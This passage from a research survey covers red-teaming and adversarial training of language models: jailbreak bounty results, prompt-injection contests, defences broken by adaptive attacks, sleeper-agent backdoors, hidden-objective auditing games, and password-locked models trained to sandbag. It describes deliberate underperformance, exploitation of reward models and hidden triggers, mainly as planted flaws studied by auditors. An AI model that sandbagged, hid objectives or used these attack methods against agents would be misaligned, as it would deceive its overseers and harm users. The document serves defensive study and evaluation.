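| One filter that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None with detail similar to an unprotected model's |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The system refused only 0.05% of production traffic. Its rate of high-risk jailbreaks was the lowest, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If its true rate were the same as that of the two-stage system above it, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one. At the earlier design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. The combined results for the three newer systems are better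 evidence of improvement, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design.

The test conditions also changed. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and paid relatively more for universal attacks. The defences also protected different Claude models. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system.

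### What an hour without a break is worth

"More than 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" is the combined time of all participants, so it doesn't show how long a single attacker would need. In the 2026 tests, the universal jailbreaks of the earlier design took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own reports, and the one against the second design took 100 hours. If 150 people each try for 20 hours, they accumulate 3,000 hours, but none of them has spent the 100 hours that the second design's jailbreak took.

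Red-teamers vary enormously in skill, so their hours are not interchangeable. If people who would never have succeeded put in three quarters of a 3,000-hour effort, only 750 hours would have seriously tested the defence.

Incentives can also affect how strong the attacks are. In the ten-question bounty, an answer qualified for payment once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so testers had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The later programme added 5% to the reward for each answer with at least 75% of the unprotected detail. In the public demo, Anthropic announced prizes only on the third day, and all four successes came on the last two days. Either the prizes or the extra time may have contributed.

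Anthropic estimated testers' hours by dividing its usage logs into fixed intervals and counting every interval in which a tester sent something. The 2026 tests used five-minute intervals. A tester who sends one message every five minutes for an hour is credited with the full hour, while one who thinks for 55 minutes and then sends 12 messages at once is credited with five minutes. For the 2025 bounty, Sharma and colleagues calibrated their estimate against a survey of testers and got 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate.

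The 2026 figures for the final system work out to 114 attempts per hour, or almost two a minute. People can hardly invent attacks that fast, so many of the attempts were probably scripted or repetitive.

### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan runs public contests on a platform called the Arena, where participants attack models without being told their names. In March and April 2025 it held a contest on AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers, with 44 scenarios and $171,800 in prizes. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), automated judges gave a quick first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK and US government institutes.

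Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 1.47% to 6.49% by Gray Swan's count. Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a log file, had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Those two averages must count or weight attempts differently from the rates by model, since no model's rate was above 6.49%.

A separate contest focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the contest's results for 13 models. Attackers could insert text in one place, such as an email. They saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so they knew more than most real attackers would.

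| Figures | Participants | Attempts | Breaks | Breaks per attempt | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 3.4% | 22 |
| Contest on hidden instructions, reported in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% | 13 |
| Latest Arena figures, December 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | 157,308 | 2.8% | 26 |

The latest figures come from Gray Swan's tracker, which shows them beside its newest contest, Hazard Hunt, held in November 2026. Hazard Hunt tested 24 models, so the figures may cover something else. In that contest, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

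Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) broke anything. Some of the others may have tried once and left, but the number of participants is still a poor measure of an attack's strength.

The similar rates in the table do not show that security stayed the same, because the models, the tasks and the definition of an attempt all changed. The latest figures count each message a participant sent. Dziemian and colleagues counted each try against a model, including tries that participants never submitted for judging. Dividing the breaks by the 67,634 submitted attacks would give a rate of 12.8% instead of 3.2%.

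The success rate per attempt is also a poor measure of how many different scenarios a model can fail in. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, the lowest rate in that contest, but participants found successful attacks in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 8.5% and failed in all 37.

### Whom to recruit, and what they miss

The four kinds of tester have different strengths, although none of these exercises set them the same task on the same model.

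Domain experts can tell whether an answer is correct and dangerous, which Ganguli and colleagues' crowd workers often couldn't do. Some of those workers asked for help with bombs or drugs, and nobody knew whether they could judge the replies. But experts are scarce, and their knowledge is limited to their field, as Wan and colleagues' annotator discovered.

Security specialists tend to examine the whole system, including the code around the model. This is valuable because, as Cunningham and colleagues found, a bug in the infrastructure can defeat a perfect classifier.

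Crowd workers are cheaper and bring everyday language and concerns. Most workers in the 2022 study earned a fixed sum for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some repeatedly filled in the same insult template. About 15% of the workers supplied 80% of the attacks.

Open contests can reach people recruiters wouldn't think to ask. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents now takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing people has shrunk. The company also runs private contests for developers, some on models without protections, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements.

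Human testers are most useful for finding failures the organiser hasn't thought of. Ganguli and colleagues found small clusters of attacks about animal abuse and subtle misinformation, and reviewers often had to label attacks "Other" because they didn't fit the list of 20 topics. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, makes the related argument that contests are useful because people keep adapting to new defences, while fixed tests become outdated.

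Still, none of this proves that automated testing would have missed the same failures. Human and automated testing are also becoming harder to separate, since some of Anthropic's bounty testers used language models to develop their attacks.

Prizes can also narrow what testers look for. Gray Swan and its partners chose the scenarios in advance, and Anthropic's questions concerned only weapons. Neither contest rewards a tester for discovering that a model gives cruel advice to bereaved people.

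The harms found in an open-ended task depend on who takes part. All the workers in the 2022 study lived in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, one was Hispanic, none was under 25 and 64% had a degree. Nobody in the study attacked the models' ability to write code, although the models' training data included Python. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff found role-play attacks that were missing from the published data. People from other countries or with different concerns might have found other harms.

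### The strain on testers

Red teamers read a lot of unpleasant text, and reviewers read conversations that someone else tried to make as bad as possible. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed professionals who had managed such work and followed much of their advice. Red teamers got clear warnings and could avoid any topic. Reviewers could preview a conversation and skip it. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how much they finished, and they shared a chat channel with one another and the researchers.

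Reviewers also rated their feelings from 0 to 4. "Upset" averaged 0.31 and "afraid" 0.24, compared with 1.73 for "attentive", and several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the work. These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 responses by 15 people, who chose whether to answer a survey from the team that paid them. Anyone who found the work too distressing might already have left.

The precautions were also uneven. Experts had advised against quotas because they add stress, yet most of the attackers were paid per task. Testers should be allowed to avoid upsetting subjects, but those subjects then get less testing. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common topics in the 2022 data. An organiser who needs to test these subjects can look for specialists who already do such work and have support for it.

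### Why contest results are hard to repeat

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks. Many failed, even against the model they had originally broken, so a single success doesn't show that an attack is reliable. Against the Claude and GPT models, the attacks succeeded again at least half the time.

Repeating the whole contest would be harder still, because the results depend so much on a few people. One template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 versions of it came from a single participant. Without that person, the models might have appeared considerably less vulnerable. Successful breaks also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so a longer contest would probably have produced more.

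Participants learn as they go, so the order of events matters. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when people had already practised on other models, which may have raised the success rate of attacks on it. Hiding the models' names helps spread effort fairly among them. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground*, a regular practice contest, bans people from sharing jailbreaks until 30 days after an event. Participants can still reuse what worked for them in earlier events.

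Outsiders can't easily check the results either. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environments but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on an open model but not on any closed model. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the UK and US institutes received everything.

Replaying the stored attacks gives a more repeatable test. Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the results depend on where the attacks came from. Only 44 of the attacks had broken Claude Opus 4.5, and those succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Since most of the collection came from weaker models, the test makes strong models look safer than they would be against people targeting them specifically.

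## Experiments on adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers train a model on known attacks, hoping it will also resist similar ones that nobody has tried yet. How well this works depends largely on where the training attacks come from, and a developer who tests with the wrong attacks can easily overestimate the model's resistance.

### The min–max idea

The standard formula comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a network mislabel it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

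min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, which rises as the network's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes an attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and E is the average over the training images. The inner step (max) searches S for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step (min) adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images. Training repeats both steps because each adjustment can make a different change the worst one.

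The min–max rule can select a different model than ordinary training would. Suppose pupils put pressure on the maths tutor in three ways, equally often. One version of the tutor gives away the answer 1%, 1% and 22% of the time, and another gives it away 10% of the time for all three. The first version has the lower average, 8% against 10%, but the min–max rule selects the second because a pupil who knew the first version's weak spot would succeed 22% of the time.

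With images, S is easy to define. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by a small fixed amount, so a picture of a cat still looks like a cat. The inner search also takes fairly little compute. It calculates which way to nudge each pixel, takes a small step, pulls the picture back if it has gone past the limit, and repeats. Starting from 100,000 random points around an image, the search kept ending at similar losses, so it was probably getting close to the worst case. Under the strongest attacks in the study, the trained networks still recognised more than 89% of handwritten digits, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

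Text has no equally natural S. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a jailbreak can reword an entire request and keep its meaning. The search is also harder because words can't be changed by small amounts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, an attack that optimises a string of added characters, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to find one 20-token string.

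The right response is also less obvious for an agent than in image classification, where each image has one correct label. An agent that reads an email containing a prompt injection has to ignore the hidden instruction and still use the rest of the email. If it stops there, the attack fails, but the user's task is left unfinished.

For language models, then, the inner step finds a bad input without any assurance that it is the worst one. Developers have several ways of doing it:

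| Form | What they train | Training data | How often the attacks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on discovered attacks | The model | Attacks that worked on an earlier version, with good responses | With each new collection |
| Perturbing internal activations | The model | Harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | At every training step |
| Training attacker and defender together | Both models | Attacks written against the current defender | Every round |
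| Training a filter on generated examples | A separate classifier | Artificial harmful and harmless conversations | With each new version of the data |
| Rapid retraining | A model already in use | Newly found attacks that still work on it | After a new kind of attack appears |

### Gemini and attacks already found

Google DeepMind used attacks on Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how they built the training data:

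1. They created varied conversations in which the model used tools, such as an email reader, and had access to private information.
2. Automated attackers wrote hidden instructions that made the model leak the information. Another program turned the successful attacks into thousands more.
3. For each successful attack, they added a warning to the prompt, collected the model's new responses, and kept those that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

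The model learned to imitate these responses and then had further training by reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks that used the email tool but none that used the calendar tool, which Shi and colleagues kept for testing. They then ran new attacks designed against each model:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
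| TAP (readable text) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic (readable text) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average. Random-looking attacks almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool, but TAP remained almost as successful with that tool as before. The table doesn't show how much of the change came from adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think this capability may have limited the improvement against readable attacks, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

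They had also tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had previously optimised against Gemini 2.0. The success rate of these attacks fell from 92% to 18%. They say that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

With the calendar tool, adding a warning to the prompt as another defence greatly reduced TAP's success rate, to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5.

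### Perturbing the model's internal activations

As a language model reads text, it turns the text into activations, long lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Unlike words, these numbers can change by small amounts, so the method from image recognition works on them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into an early part f and a later part g, and trained it in two steps:

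- inner step: choose δ, up to a size limit, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)
- outer step: adjust the model to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Here x is a harmful request, ỹ a harmful answer and y a refusal. The inner step finds the small change that pushes the model hardest towards the harmful answer, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite that change. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once and also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

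On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding perturbations cut it to 0.9%. Refusal training alone raised the success rate of PAIR, which writes readable attacks, from 8.9% to 14.3%, but adding perturbations cut it to 3.3%. Some of the improvement may come from a related technique that the researchers used at the same time, which perturbs the numbers representing the input words.

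The main advantage of this training is that it takes much less computation than searching for attacks. On an older Llama model, it took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while a method that searched for GCG attacks during training took more than 6,500 times as much. But the limit on the size of δ does not restrict what an attacker can write, so a real jailbreak may shift the activations further than anything in training. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand.

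### Training the attacker and defender together

Text attacks can also keep up with the model if the attacker learns during training. In *CoDeL* (2026), a search program evolves new prompt injections each round, and the defender trains on conversations with and without them. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains the attacker alone at first so that the defender doesn't dominate.

OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published example of adversarial training. In a smaller controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could refine its attacks by querying the defender, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The learning attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender.

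They then used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of the attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held one dataset from each kind of task, and all of agentic coding, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. In a replica of the public prompt injection contest, where GPT-Red could practise on its target, its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Robustness to one class of direct attack that an early GPT-Red had discovered rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

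OpenAI's announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, so this figure is weaker evidence about other attackers than the tests on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-Red had also trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better.

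### Filters and rapid retraining

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a written "constitution" that sets out what is allowed and forbidden. Cunningham and colleagues trained new filters for successive versions of the system. One filter, which reads the main model's activations and takes very little compute, needed only about a quarter of the examples, and adding more did not improve it.

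They tested this filter on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teamers, excluding anyone whose attacks had been used in training. Its best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks. The new attacks by human testers provide stronger evidence because those testers could adapt to the system. The training is only loosely adversarial, since its examples do not come from a search for the current filter's worst mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using automated red teaming to improve the training examples.

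A developer can also retrain a system already in use whenever a new kind of attack appears. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes doing this with a browser agent that can click, type and read email for its user. OpenAI trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and let it try each attack in a simulator. The attacker could read the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent, concentrating on attacks that still work, and uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic likewise retrained a filter after a report about Claude Fable 5.

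In December 2025, this process led to a new version for all Atlas users. In OpenAI's demonstration, a malicious email had made the earlier agent send a resignation letter when the user wanted an out-of-office reply. The updated agent caught the attack, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, but a spokesperson would not say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. OpenAI had used the same attack to improve its defences, so the updated agent should at least have caught it.

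### Twelve defences tested again

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks used the same kinds of search loop as other automated red teams, but the researchers tuned them to each defence and gave them large budgets.

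| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

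The original tests had overstated robustness for two main reasons. Many used fixed collections of attacks that had worked on earlier models, and some defences had used examples of such attacks in their design or training. Others ran general-purpose search programs with small budgets and did not adjust them to the defence. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under the new search. Information about how the defence worked also helped the search, which succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without it and 95% of the time with it.

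The resulting rule is to test a defence with attackers who know how it works, design their attacks around it and have ample resources. If these attackers fail, the defence has passed a serious test but may still be insecure. Nasr and colleagues also recommend using human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded in every scenario.

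These results show that the defences can fail, but not how much protection they give against ordinary attackers. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored cost, and they chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated attacks.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. When Shi and colleagues compared adaptive attacks with older ones across 24 combinations of attack and defence, the older attack did better in eight. They suspect that some defences did not make the model safe but made the attacker's feedback too noisy to learn from. Testers should therefore run old attacks as well as new ones. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) addresses a similar problem, which is that an attacker learns nothing if it always fails against a strong model. It first trains the attacker on a series of increasingly robust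 models, and finds that frontier models and recent defences remain vulnerable.

Adaptive attacks also work better than older ones against the newest models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Newer versions were not always more robust.

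### More attacks or more kinds of attack

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes better training data. They used two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of 560 training tasks and RL-Hammer 33%. The researchers trained models on each attacker's successes, either through imitation of good responses or through reinforcement learning. They then ran three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from a different benchmark and recorded the highest success rate. They also tried their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

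| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of successful attacks produced a less robust model than training on RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons. With 40 tasks, however, each task is worth 2.5 points, so two of the four gaps amount to a single task. Only the 20-point gap is large. The results show that training on more successful attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but they are weak evidence that it makes the defence worse.

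He and colleagues blame a lack of variety, the same narrowing that affects other attackers trained only to succeed. PIPETTE-Red tries to prevent it with an extra reward:

r = success × (1 − ES)

Success is 1 or 0. ES, the "explainability score", runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the strategies already discovered explain the new attack. A language model first describes how each attack works, so rewording an old strategy should earn almost nothing. Training on PIPETTE-Red's attacks gave the lowest success rate in every row of the table. PIPETTE-Red also produced the largest collection of attacks, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of size.

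The complete PIPETTE system, which also changes how the defender learns, cut the success rate of the strongest search attack from 92.5% to 10% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The test falls short of the standard set by Nasr and colleagues because the attacker was a small model with general instructions not designed to beat PIPETTE. In the same tests, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded only 12.5% of the time, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues achieved. This is partly because the underlying model was already hard to attack, with a success rate of only 17.5% when undefended.

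### The cost to ordinary users

A model can learn to resist attacks by becoming less useful. In the PIPETTE experiments, Llama 3.1 8B completed 39 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 15 after learning to imitate good responses to RL-Hammer's attacks. This drop also makes its low attack success rate less impressive, because a model that can't finish the user's task may be unable to finish the attacker's.

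Reinforcement learning did less damage, leaving the same model with 29 completed tasks. But a single reward for the whole task gives zero both to a model that obeys the attacker and to one that resists but stops too early. The full version of PIPETTE adds feedback on individual words. It checks whether each word is more likely when the model is told to ignore the attack or to follow it, and rewards words that are more likely in the first case. With this change, Llama completed 40 tasks.

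Larger developers report smaller losses. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that it also checked for over-refusal. Google's main published evidence, however, is that Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models in a public ranking, which does not show how well it would have performed without adversarial training.

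Sharma and colleagues reported that the earlier Constitutional Classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The later system cut refusals to 0.05%, but these could still fall mostly on particular users. If scientific questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, the later system would refuse one scientific question in 20. Cunningham and colleagues did find that a filter that used little compute flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other filters did.

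Developers can also limit stricter rules to a subset of users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Most users avoid these extra refusals, provided that the flags are accurate.

### Sleeper agents and flaws that training can hide

Adversarial training can stop a model from showing a bad behaviour in tests without removing the behaviour from the model. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built "sleeper agents", models that behaved harmfully only when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training could even strengthen this hidden behaviour.

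Suppose a red team doesn't know the trigger for a model's harmful behaviour but finds other prompts that cause it. Training then penalises the model for misbehaving on those prompts. This can remove the behaviour altogether, or it can teach the model to distinguish the red team's prompts from the real trigger, and in either case the model will pass the red team's next test.

Sheshadri and colleagues later tried perturbing activations, which does not require knowing the trigger. They report that this made removing hidden behaviours much more effective. Their suggestion that it solves the sleeper agent problem seems too strong, because the method still needed a rough description of the unwanted behaviour, which a developer who doesn't suspect a flaw would not have. Their triggers also included fixed strings such as "CalatheaOrnata", which are simpler than a model's belief about the date.

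### Keeping training and test attacks apart

Suppose the maths tutor has ten weaknesses, and its developer trains it on attacks that exploit eight of them. The tutor learns to resist those attacks completely, but attacks on the other two weaknesses still work half the time. The attack success rate is 0% in a test that uses only the eight familiar kinds and 10% in a test that uses all ten equally, but it is 50% for an attacker who discovers one of the other two weaknesses.

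Removing exact duplicates from the test does not solve this, because a reworded attack exploits the same weakness. The separation between training and test has to match the claim the developer wants to make. To claim that a defence works with new tools, the developer must keep some tools out of training, as Shi and colleagues did with the calendar. Claims about new kinds of work need whole areas held back, as Wallace and colleagues did with coding, and claims about new attackers need test attacks from different people or programs.

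Even properly separated attacks become outdated. GPT-5.6 resisted every valid human attack from the 2025 prompt injection contest, but people had written those attacks against earlier models.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker for each defended model and treats examples the attacker has already seen as the harder test. A defence that holds on those examples has resisted an attacker that had time to prepare. If the defended model had also trained on them, the same result might only show that it had memorised them.

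Test attacks can also influence a system without entering its training data, for example when developers use them to choose a checkpoint. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of filters, they chose the weights that did best on the test set. This probably had little effect on the result for their best pair, since equal weights worked almost as well.

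## Trials with planted flaws, and models that recognise tests

Researchers can learn how often a red team misses flaws by running a positive control, in which one group trains a flaw into a model and another group looks for it without knowing what it is. Kaur found that developers almost never report the results of such trials.

Such a trial also needs sound models, because otherwise a tester could get a perfect score by calling every model flawed. The hit rate is the share of flawed models the tester flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound models the tester flags. Suppose the organisers make 20 versions of the maths tutor and train ten of them to mark wrong answers as right whenever a pupil sounds upset.

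| Tester | Flawed tutors flagged | Sound tutors flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80% | 10% |
| B | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 90% | 60% |

B finds more of the flaws, but its alarms are much weaker evidence. An alarm from A multiplies the odds of a flaw by 8 (0.8/0.1), while one from B multiplies them by only 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Their reports of no flaw are about equally informative, since A's divides the odds by 4.5 and B's divides them by 4. Even A's alarms would mostly be false if the flaw were rare. If one tutor in 100 had it, only about one in 13 of the tutors A flagged would be flawed.

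Ten flawed models are also too few for a precise estimate. With eight hits in ten, the 95% confidence interval for A's hit rate runs from 44% to 97%. Most published trials have used fewer than ten models.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a subtler flaw. They first trained a model on documents about invented quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks. It learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly, and it also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents.

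Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, attacking the model with prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and didn't find the objective.

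Lack of access most likely caused the failure, because the planted documents described the whole scheme to anyone who could find them. But only one team worked under those conditions, so skill or luck may have contributed. The result also provides little evidence about false alarms, since every team examined the same flawed model.

### Programs as auditors

Human teams spend days on one model, so it is hard to repeat a trial often enough to estimate a hit rate. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the same hidden-objective game to an AI agent, which found the answer in 13% of its investigations. When another program combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Ten independent investigations at 13% would have a 75% chance of including at least one correct answer, so part of the difficulty may be recognising the right answer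 among the wrong ones. A different agent, which searched broadly for odd behaviour, found seven of ten flaws that researchers had planted through a model's instructions.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the broad kind of search. The tester describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditing model plays the user and simulates any tools the target model tries to use, and a judge scores the resulting conversation for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic tried it on 14 frontier models with 111 starting descriptions. Petri can find flaws that nobody planted, but nobody then knows how many it missed, so it needs trials with planted flaws as much as a human team does.

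*AuditBench* (2026) supplies a larger set of models with planted flaws. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The paper compares how often an auditing agent succeeded with different tools. The most useful tools sent the target a wide variety of prompts. Some interpretability tools worked well by themselves but did not help the agent, which suggests that testers should measure how often the whole auditing process succeeds rather than test each tool separately.

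### Models trained to hide an ability

The hardest published trial concerns sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. Sandbagging could mislead a developer into releasing a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and "password-locked" two of them, training them to do worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The password proved that these two models still had the ability, and the rules required it to raise their score on at least one task by ten percentage points or more.

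The other three models had lost at most five points on any task. But the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. The team could read transcripts, try different prompts, compare the models with a weaker one, and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three sound models.

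Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked genuine. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, transcripts and prompts had mostly been enough to catch the sandbaggers, though one went undetected. The probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one of the final sandbaggers. But double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team could not tell which of its contradictory results to trust.

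In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored every sandbagger's full performance. Training the models to stop refusing did not work, and neither did training on demonstrations of tasks on which they were not sandbagging. The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the correct demonstrations sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging.

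If training on one demonstration raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, the model may have been holding back, or it may have needed to see what a good answer looks like. Testers who only want to know how capable the model is don't need to know which, because it can reach 60% either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging, even though it is unreliable for detecting it.

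The recovery was impressive, but the tasks had clear right answers, so a stronger model could supply the demonstrations. Testers may have no demonstrations for open-ended tasks, or for tasks that no person or trusted model can do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model has developed on its own. They had only ten models across both games and one blue team, so they do not offer a general detection rate.

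### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted flaws applies to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find, and natural flaws could be easier or harder. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models had no need to reason about when to hold back, and reading their reasoning would have revealed nothing. A model that sandbagged as part of a plan might write the plan down, which would make it easier to catch. But it might also notice attempts to draw out its abilities and resist them, which no password-locked model does.

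The way organisers plant a flaw also affects how easily it is found. In *AuditBench*, the agent found behaviours more easily when the researchers had planted them through written documents than when they had trained the model on examples of the behaviour. An overall hit rate therefore depends partly on the mix of planting methods. It would be more useful to plant the same flaw in several ways and report each result separately.

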